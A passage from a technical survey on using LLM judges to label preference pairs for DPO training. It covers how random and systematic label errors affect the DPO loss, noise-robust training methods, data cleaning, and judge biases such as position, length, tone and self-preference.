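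Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on ties as the main cause. They had the judge give its true/false verdict before its explanation rather than after. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this produced more ties in all four settings, but the policies trained on its labels were better in all eight comparisons. Accuracy and the policy's results mostly moved in the same direction, both in this experiment and in one on judging all criteria in a single call. Accuracy and usefulness therefore conflict mainly in the comparison between ratings and true/false verdicts.

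### What carries over to DPO

DPO discards the size of the scores, so reward variance itself doesn't affect it. In the example with three answers, this reverses the ranking of the two reward models. The one with tightly packed scores picks the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected, which is ideal for DPO. The one with widely spread scores picks the second-best answer as chosen.

A DPO judge must still distinguish between the policy's own answers. If two answers tie, or differ by less than the judge's verdicts vary between runs, the label is nearly random. How much this matters depends on how the developer builds the pairs. With Zhang and colleagues' eight rewards, taking the best and worst answers gives a clear preference for an answer scored 0.8 over one scored 0, although the choice among the six top answers is arbitrary. Drawing the rejected answer at random, as Tülu 3 did, would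 select another answer scored 0.8 five times out of seven, and the judge's scores would then give no information about which answer in the pair is better.

The spacing of the scores also matters when developers use it to decide which pairs to keep or how much weight to give them. Viswanathan and colleagues, for example, kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences. If a judge's scores were badly spaced, this method would select the wrong pairs even if the judge had ordered every pair correctly.

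The point that the best judge depends on the policy also carries over, because a judge may be good at telling apart one model's mistakes and poor at telling apart another's. This may be one reason the 27B Skywork model performed so differently as a labeller for Chen and colleagues' Qwen policy and for Frick and colleagues' Llama policy.

### Harder test pairs

Defenders of accuracy can reply that the test pairs are to blame, and that accuracy on harder, more relevant pairs would predict training results better. RM-Bench was an early attempt to build such pairs. Its wrong answers can differ from the right ones by a single word. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A leading reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

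Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies that PPO had trained on them, in mathematics, coding and safety. RM-Bench scores correlated more strongly with the policies' results (0.55, p = 0.07) than RewardBench scores did (0.21, p = 0.51), but neither correlation is significant at the 5% level. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three subjects, and these are not independent tests. They also used the hard comparisons for mathematics and safety but the ones with matching styles for code, and a different choice might have changed the RM-Bench correlation.

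The DPO results of Shinoda and colleagues allow a rough check of the same idea. Across their nine labellers, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons has a correlation of about 0.4 with the length-controlled win rate for both policies, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for average accuracy. Its correlation with the raw win rate is negative, at −0.2 for Llama and −0.5 for Gemma. The hard comparisons and the length-controlled win rate both penalise a preference for long answers, unlike the raw win rate. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine related labellers, but they suggest that a judge benchmark has to match what the developer wants from the policy.

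*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes that matching much further. It tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user would like. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the user's known wishes and another that deliberately ignores them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model identified the right answer at most 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas.

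Ma and colleagues then used PPO to train a half-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policies' results was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests of personalisation. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't make up for the small number of models. The comparison also favours their benchmark, because they tested the policies on its questions and graded them by the same users' wishes.

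RM-Bench and Personalized RewardBench have harder pairs than RewardBench, but neither is on-policy. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers in RM-Bench and Gemini wrote those in Personalized RewardBench, while the policies were much smaller models. Even the human votes that best predicted Frick and colleagues' DPO results were about other models' answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram came closest, since they measured judges' accuracy on the same pool that the policies trained on, but the policies hadn't written those answers either.

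## How random and systematic label errors act in DPO

In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, two labellers with the same RewardBench score produced DPO policies whose answers differed in length by 40%. Arithmetic on the DPO loss shows how this can happen. The effect of a judge's errors depends on both their number and whether they are random or follow some feature of the answers.

### Random errors

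Suppose a judge flips a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels at random. If people prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the label now favours it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves that ordinary DPO fits this mixture instead of $p$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the margin that minimises the loss is the log-odds of the mixture. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so the preference keeps its direction but the margin is roughly halved.

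Random errors shrink clear preferences more than weak ones. At the same error rate, a pair with $p = 0.6$ keeps 59% of its log-odds (0.41 becomes 0.24), while a pair with $p = 0.99$ keeps only 29% (4.60 becomes 1.35). This makes it harder to tell from the labels which answers are much better and which are only slightly better. If every margin shrank by half, a developer could correct for it by halving $\beta$, but no single change to $\beta$ can correct for uneven shrinkage.

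These targets are averages over many similar pairs. A real dataset usually contains each pair once, with one label, and a policy that trains for long enough can memorise individual wrong labels. DPO makes this worse by giving more weight to pairs that the policy orders differently from the label. If the policy correctly prefers an answer by a margin of 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12. A wrong label on the same pair makes the margin −2 and has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. If one label in five is wrong, the wrong labels have more total weight than the right ones (0.2 × 0.88 against 0.8 × 0.12), and the margin shrinks until the two totals are equal, at 1.39.

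### Adding noise on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much label errors harm DPO in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users helpfully. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, using them both to label the training data and to measure how often the trained policy beat its SFT version. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and repeated each run five to ten times.

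Adding ten points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still beat its SFT version at 45% noise, but DPO with completely random labels made it slightly worse.

The log-odds alone don't explain this curve, since they fall fastest when noise is low. A better explanation is that the signal becomes hard to find among the errors. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show for a simplified class of policies that training on labels with random flips takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same guarantee. (This applies to their corrected version of DPO, described below.)

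| Labels flipped | Target log-odds when $p = 0.9$ | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.16 | 100 |

By this rule, raising a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% helps as much as having four times as much data, while raising it from 80% to 90% helps less than doubling the data. This fits Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that better labels helped far more when the original labels were close to random.

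Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, report results that allow a rough check of the rule. They trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and used it to label up to 50,000 more. The probe agreed with the original labels on 57% to 62% of pairs, so under the rule 50,000 of its labels are equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 2,900 original ones. In their DPO experiments, policies trained on probe labels did better than policies trained on 1,000 original labels for four of five models, and worse than those trained on 2,500 for all five. The close match may be partly luck, because a probe's errors aren't random.

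Galatolo and Beloucif also conclude that DPO is the least robust to noise of the four training methods they tried. DPO policies trained on probe labels won or tied only 33% to 39% of comparisons with policies trained on all 50,000 original labels. For identity preference optimisation (IPO), the range was 55% to 94%. IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between a pair's margin and a fixed target, so widening the margin beyond the target increases the loss.

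However, a method that learned nothing from its labels would also look robust on this test. On two other datasets, IPO policies trained on coin-flip labels beat those trained on probe labels in all ten comparisons. With DPO, policies trained on probe labels beat those trained on coin flips in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three datasets. DPO seems sensitive to wrong labels, but this may be partly because it learns more from its labels in general.

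### Systematic errors

Gao and colleagues compared uniform random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random disturbances to each answer's score, and found that the three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate. They concluded that harm depends on the rate of noise, not the kind. But none of the three kinds depended on a surface feature such as length.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Judge A mislabels 20% of all pairs at random. Judge B is biased toward long answers, so it labels 98% of those 600 pairs correctly but only 65% of the other 400.

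| | Gold labels | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the longer answer is better | 600 | 480 | 588 |
| Correct when the shorter answer is better | 400 | 320 | 260 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 84.8% |
| Pairs with the longer answer chosen | 600 | 560 | 728 |

Judge B is more accurate, but its labels favour length much more strongly than the gold labels do. Judge A's errors slightly weaken the real link between length and quality. This difference would remain even if the judges were equally accurate. If Judge B were right on only 53% of the 400 pairs, both judges would score exactly 80%, and Judge B would still choose the longer answer 776 times.

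The log-odds show what a policy could learn from each judge's labels, assuming it can recognise both the better answer and the longer one. Judge A's labels have log-odds of 1.39 whether the better answer is longer or shorter, so they don't favour length. Judge B's have log-odds of 3.89 when the better answer is longer and 0.62 when it is shorter. These values fit a score of 2.26 for quality, with 1.64 added when the better answer is longer and subtracted when it is shorter. Judge B's labels therefore carry a stronger quality signal than Judge A's, but they also favour longer answers. They could train the better policy for answers of similar length and the worse one where length varies. A policy that can't recognise the better answer could learn only the preference for length from Judge B's labels, and more pairs would strengthen that preference.

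Few studies directly compare random and systematic label errors at the same accuracy. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) does so for image generators, comparing random flips with a bias towards animated pictures over photorealistic ones. Its corrected method showed the largest visible advantages over plain DPO with model-based labellers and with the systematic bias. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tests an alternative to DPO that trains the policy to match a reward model instead of the raw labels. This alternative did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Both results suggest that plain DPO has more room for improvement when label errors are systematic, though neither study compares two LLM judges.

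### Changing the loss

The oldest remedies assume random errors. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Eric Mitchell proposed *conservative DPO* in 2023, which mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

This is a form of label smoothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training stops widening a pair's margin at 2.20, which limits memorisation but doesn't restore the margin lost to label noise. In the example with $p = 0.9$ and 20% flips, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 lowers the target margin further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

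Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead, in a method they call *robust DPO*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels, so the target returns to 2.20. However, every pair now produces a stronger update, including the mislabelled ones. The method also assumes that the error rate is known and is the same for all pairs, although in practice developers can tune the rate on held-out data.

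Robust DPO works very well when its assumption holds. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels randomly flipped. Robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, matching DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. A similar correction raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94 in online reinforcement learning.

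For Judge B the assumption fails, because its error rate averages 15.2% but is 2% in one group and 35% in the other. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.152$ would correct the 98% to 119%, an impossible probability for which the loss has no minimum, so training would keep favoring the longer answers more and more strongly. It would correct the 65% only to 72%, so the length bias would get worse.

Label smoothing makes a weaker assumption and can help with imperfect real labels. When Galatolo and Beloucif applied smoothing of 0.4 to their smallest DPO policy, its share of wins and ties against the policy trained on original labels rose from 37% to 67.2%. Most of the gain came from ties, which rose from 20% to 42.6%, while wins rose from 17% to 24.6%.

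### Estimating which labels are wrong

*PLC-DPO* (2026) observes that most noise-robust methods weight, smooth or filter labels and don't address pairs whose label should be reversed. An exception is Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, who estimate during training how likely each label is to be correct. Each annotator, whether a person or a model, has a reliability $\eta$, the share of its labels that are right. Training then alternates between three steps:

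1. Compute $\hat p$, the policy's current probability that the labelled answer really is the better one.
2. Combine it with the annotator's reliability to get a confidence in the label, $w = \hat p\,\eta \,/\, [\hat p\,\eta + (1-\hat p)(1-\eta)]$.
3. Train on the label with weight $w$ and on its reverse with weight $1-w$, then move $\eta$ towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels.

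With $\eta = 0.9$, confidence in the label is 0.9 when the policy gives the labelled answer a 50% chance of being better. If that chance is only 10%, confidence falls to 0.5 and the pair no longer pushes training towards either answer. If it is 2%, confidence falls to 0.16 and training mostly follows the reversed label.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on on-policy answers to UltraFeedback prompts. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

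| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Robust DPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Robust DPO had corrected for random flips almost perfectly, but here it did no better than ordinary DPO. RE-PO gained seven points with Mistral, though much of that gain depends on the starting value of $\eta$. Starting at 0.9 gave 35.5, while three other starting values gave between 30.9 and 31.4.

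RE-PO also treats all labels in these datasets as coming from a single annotator, so it can detect an error only when the policy disagrees with the label. The proof that RE-PO recovers the true reliability assumes that the policy's probabilities are already correct. With a judge like B, the policy may also learn to favor longer responses, and its agreement with the judge would then raise confidence in the labels that length bias made wrong. Errors should be easier to find with several annotators who have different faults. On MultiPref, which has 227 human annotators, RE-PO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 and Mistral's from 28.8 to 31.8.

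### Adding a few trusted labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the errors by measuring them. Their method, debiased DPO, needs a small set of pairs with trusted labels, which the judge also labels. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge's data}} - \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{trusted pairs, judge's labels}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{trusted pairs, trusted labels}}\right)$$

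The part in brackets estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. With Judge B, this estimate would be largest on pairs where the shorter answer is better, and nobody would have to know in advance that length was the problem. If the trusted pairs contain different kinds of answers from the judge's data, weights adjust for the mismatch, but the trusted pairs must still cover the answers on which the judge errs.

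The experiments used deliberately biased judges. In dialogue, the judge favoured answers to which its own model assigned high probability, and its labels matched the trusted labels 67.1% of the time. In summarisation, the judge favoured long summaries, and its labels matched 63.1% of the time. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data and came from another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, although the method is meant for human labels. The reference, DPO\*, is ordinary DPO trained with trusted labels for all the data.

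| Task and grader | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku | 57.03% | 59.67% | 64.49% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.77% | 55.38% | 58.92% |
| Summarisation, Claude Haiku | 71.81% | 74.59% | 81.56% |
| Summarisation, GPT | 71.94% | 74.10% | 77.16% |

The correction closed roughly 30% to 40% of the gap to DPO\*. The dialogue gains are uncertain, since each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points and comes from a single trained policy. The summarisation results are more certain, with margins of about 1.1 points. The gains are slightly smaller under GPT's grades, which are the fairer test because Haiku supplied the trusted labels as well as grading.

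Even with only 10% trusted labels, debiased DPO scored 73.35% on summarisation under Haiku, compared with 72.49% for ordinary DPO with 30%. Under GPT, the two scored about the same. A developer with some reliable labels may therefore get more from them by using them to correct the judge than by mixing them with the judge's labels.

### Cleaning the data first

Developers can also look for suspect pairs before training and either remove them or reverse their labels, without changing the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets, using Llama 3 8B and DPO. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to each policy's answers.

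| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o finds errors, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o finds errors, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

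Removing suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels in all eight comparisons here. Reversal is risky because the cleaning method also flags some correct labels. If 60 of 100 suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40 errors, and by the rule for random noise those 100 pairs are then about as useful as four clean ones. Yeh and Li also found that many suspect pairs had vague prompts or two poor answers, and changing the label doesn't fix either problem.

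The majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset, ahead of the single LLM judge. But the scores appear to be noisy between runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected gave 3.27, far below both no cleaning and the majority vote, which removes those pairs and others. Label quality is unlikely to explain such a low score. Each policy also went through SFT on the chosen answers of its own dataset before DPO, so part of any difference may come from SFT.

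Filtering also has drawbacks. *PORT* (2026) points out that it brings back the expense and errors of a separate reward model, and may discard a whole pair when only a few of its tokens are bad. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with a clear quality gap improved results when errors fell mostly on close pairs, even though this discarded over half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because clear pairs were then as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. They measured the gap with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage no developer has. A developer's filter will have biases. Where it shares them with the original judge, it will approve the judge's systematic errors and may remove some of the correct labels that contradict them.

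## How reliable judges' labels are, and which biases they carry

A developer deciding whether to pay for a second judge or another round of cleaning needs to know how often judges' labels differ from people's, and whether different judges make the same errors.

### Agreement with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges dating from April 2024 to March 2026. On MT-Bench comparisons where people had a preference, the judges picked the answer people preferred 79% to 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where every item has an objectively correct answer, their accuracy ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o scored 83% on MT-Bench and 67% on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released almost two years later, scored 85% and 96%. Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers, but they agree with people about chat answers hardly more often than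 older judges do.

Judges may have little room for improvement on the chat test. *MindTailor* (2026) cites the MT-Bench team's finding that people agreed with each other on about 81% of comparisons excluding ties and 63% including them.

Norman and colleagues argue that the percentages overstate the judges' reliability. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. But correcting for chance can't explain so large a drop. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement. More likely, the percentages exclude ties and the kappas include them. If so, judges and people disagree largely about whether one answer is better.

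*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows the same pattern with newer judges. On 150 comparisons of research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict as people about 64% of the time and the opposite verdict only 7% to 10%. The opposite verdicts matter more for DPO because it normally has no label for a tie.

Agreement can be lower on real DPO data. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 on 439 pairs from five public DPO datasets. The judges agreed with the datasets' own labels on 72% to 80% of the pairs. Some of the rejected answers may be as good as the chosen ones, so a disagreement isn't necessarily the judge's error.

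### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Developers often treat agreement among several judges as a sign that the labels are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested that assumption on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored every answer on whether it met the task's requirements, whether its language was acceptable and whether it contained hallucinations. The table compares their results with those from the research ideas and from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which people and a judge decided whether answers broke a given rule.

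| What they judged | Measure | Judge and person | Two people | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Same verdict, with ties | 64–65% | 44% | 82% |
| Research ideas | No opposite verdicts | 90–93% | 90% | 93% |
| Rule violations | Same verdict | 87% | 89% | – |
| Indian languages, task requirements | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Indian languages, acceptable language | Correlation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
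| Indian languages, hallucinations | Correlation | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In the last two rows, the judges agree with each other as much as people do, but their agreement with people reaches only 58% and 66% of the human level. The last column alone would therefore make the judges look reliable. Averaging the judges helps little, because the average moves towards what they have in common. The same judges reached 88% of the human level on task requirements, which a reader can check.

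Mukherjee and colleagues also avoid the common mistake of comparing a judge with the average of three people, but each person with only one other. Averaging removes some of the noise, which gives the judge an advantage. On task requirements, this alone would have raised the judges' correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the correlation between people.

By contrast, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from the literature that good judges agree with people on subjective questions at least as well as people agree with each other. The MT-Bench figures fit that conclusion, but the Indian-language ones don't. The judges' weaker command of these languages may explain part of the gap, although they did well when judging whether the same answers met task requirements.

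### The same judge, asked again

An LLM judge doesn't always give the same verdict when it judges the same pair again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged about 80 pairs ten times. On average, 6% to 8% of Gemini's verdicts and 3% of Claude's differed from the judge's majority verdict on the pair. The instability was concentrated in a few pairs. Claude gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the pairs, but on the rest, more than a third of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict.

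Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a higher flip rate, 13.6%, for two small OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of similarly good answers. He estimates that it takes a majority vote over 11 calls to match the result of 50 calls 95% of the time. He randomised the order of the answers between calls, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance.

### Human labels, AI labels and mixtures

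In the best-known comparison of human and AI labels as training data, by Lee and colleagues in 2023, people liked the two resulting policies equally. The study used reinforcement learning and mostly tested summaries, so it is limited evidence about DPO with a current judge. The agreement figures suggest that whether human or AI labels are better depends on the task. A recent judge may well label questions with checkable answers better than a typical annotator, but it may apply standards that people don't share on matters of taste or culture.

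A developer can also have people label some of the pairs, and those on which judges disagree are obvious candidates. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 judges labelled 50,013 pairs. On 11,524 of them (23%), at least a third of the judges that picked a winner disagreed with the majority.

A judge's confidence can also indicate how reliable its label is. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most of their bias tests, an irrelevant change to the prompt flipped 30% of the verdicts to which the model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

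Neither signal finds errors that all judges make confidently. People also disagree most on close pairs, so their labels on the pairs sent to them may be noisy. Having people label a random sample of pairs avoids both problems and could supply the trusted pairs that Xia and colleagues' debiased DPO needs.

### Position

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The test is to swap the two answers and see whether the judge still prefers the same one. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is repeated, so a good test subtracts the rate of those changes. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of edited images, swapping reversed 60.9% of one judge's verdicts and repetition reversed 10.5%.

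Lukassen and colleagues made this subtraction for seven LLM judges. Swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026. It would be easy to conclude that the problem is almost solved, but results on other tasks contradict this:

- Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench. When it had to tell sound research designs from flawed copies in *Tampered ML* (2026), it had one of the most visible position effects of the models tested.
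- Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight bias on MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 pairs on which it chose the second summary in both orders and only one on which it chose the first in both.

The direction of position bias can depend on the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of similar length, with the original article placed either before or after them. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the two summaries were swapped, and in seven of eight settings the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. Norman and colleagues' position-bias score measures only a judge's overall lean towards one position, so a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score zero even if its verdicts often flip. They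 also counted flips for 16 of their judges, and the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs.

Reasoning doesn't remove position bias either. *Tampered ML* tested several reasoning models, including Opus 4.6. Some of them wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

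Position bias harms DPO less than its reputation suggests, provided that the developer randomises the order of the answers. Position is then unrelated to the answers' properties, so the resulting errors act like random ones. If the larger model's answer always comes first, a judge that prefers the first answer will systematically favour the larger model.

### Length

*Length bias* is a preference for longer or shorter answers that their quality doesn't justify. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes one measure of it, the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. For Judge B in the previous section, that is 98% minus 65%, or 33 points.

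Zarei and colleagues measured the effect by controlling the length of the summaries. Before they did so, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They then held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, which reduced the average difference to about one word and the longer summary's share of wins to 57%. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

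*Judging the Judges* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Over the whole test, most judges leaned towards longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones.

Newer judges may tend to favour shorter answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalized padding, often rejecting the better answer when it was the padded one. A developer who applies a length penalty out of habit could therefore make a new judge's bias worse.

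Norman and colleagues report that length bias has nearly vanished, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is hard to believe, and their measure probably misses something. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.02, and Zarei and colleagues found 0.25 on their uncontrolled summaries.

The usual corrections are to adjust the scores for length or to pair answers of similar length, as Olmo 3's developers did for chat prompts. Telling the judge to ignore length isn't enough, since Lukassen and colleagues' prompts did so and the bias remained. Asking the writing models for a given length doesn't work reliably. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, only 7% to 60% of the first drafts came within 10% of the target, so a program counted the words and sent drafts back until they fitted.

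### Formatting and tone

The best test of *formatting bias* is to give a judge the same content with and without headings, lists and bold text. RM-Bench does this, and its results for FsfairX show that the bias can be strong in a reward model. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so we can't tell from their results whether the LLM judges of 2026 still have this bias.

In the tests of tone, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Judges from 2026 reacted as strongly as those from 2024. Across the tests with padding and tone together, the newer judges' accuracy fell by 12 to 17 points. Part of the reaction to tone may be justified, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

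A developer can reduce these biases by rewriting both answers in a neutral style before judging, but the judge then labels text that the policy won't train on. A developer can also train the judge against them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with DPO, using pairs of judgments in which the chosen one was unaffected by changes in order, length or format and the rejected one changed with them.

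### The judge's own text and its relatives'

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, and *family preference* is its tendency to favour answers from models by the same developer. Both are hard to measure because the favoured answers may be better. In Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues' *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), GPT-3.5 rated coding answers from 14 models. It gave its own answers an average of 3.69 out of 5, behind GPT-4's 3.98 but ahead of every open model, the best of which averaged 3.39. The ratings alone can't show whether GPT-3.5's answers were the second best or whether it overrated them.

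A fair test of self-preference compares the judge with other judges on the same answers, or uses tasks with checkable solutions. Zarei and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries, with other judges and found no self-preference overall. *Judging the Judges* found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favor their own model family.

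Earlier research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found both biases and linked them to how predictable a text is to the judge. In on-policy data, both answers come from the policy, so neither has a family advantage, but the judge may still favour the one with more familiar wording. Choosing a judge from another family, the usual correction, would not fully remove this preference.

### Citations and claims of authority

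*Authority bias* is undue trust in an answer that cites a source or sounds official. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, links and quotations to one answer in each pair. These additions affected judges from 2026 as strongly as those from 2024, but the effect no longer looked like deference, because a citation did the most harm when it was attached to the better answer.

The typed decision models show this most clearly. Their median accuracy was 66% without citations, 81% when the worse answer had a citation, and 41% when the better answer had one. These judges were avoiding the citation, so the rise to 81% isn't evidence of good judgment. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, so real ones might have a different effect. A confident tone without any source might also have a different effect.

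Claims about popularity no longer bias newer LLM judges. None of the five from 2026 showed a bias when the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse answer, though five of the eight typed decision models did. Attaching a famous model's name to an answer also biased none of the five LLM judges, but it biased three of the eight typed decision models.

### Keeping only consistent verdicts

A common safeguard is to judge every pair in both orders and keep only those with the same winner each time. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second, and that these errors are independent. Judging once in random order gives 75% accuracy. With both orders, the judge is right both times on 54% of pairs and wrong both times on 4%, so the filter keeps 58% of the pairs, and 93% of their labels are correct.

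Under the previous section's rule for random errors, the 58 pairs the filter keeps from every 100 are worth about 43 clean pairs, while all 100 with single verdicts are worth 25. But the filter needs 200 calls to the judge, and the same number of calls could label 200 pairs once each, which would be worth 50 clean pairs. The filter therefore makes most sense when generating answers or training the model costs more than judging.

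At Lukassen and colleagues' prices, judging as many pairs as Tülu 3 used, each in both orders, would cost roughly $170 to $3,950 with the LLM judges of 2026 and $11 to $109 with typed decision models. All eight typed decision models have a position bias, so judging in both orders matters more for them than for the LLM judges.

The filter removes close pairs far more often than clear ones. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), small judges compared school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text in both orders, which is the share of pairs the filter would keep.

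| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% |

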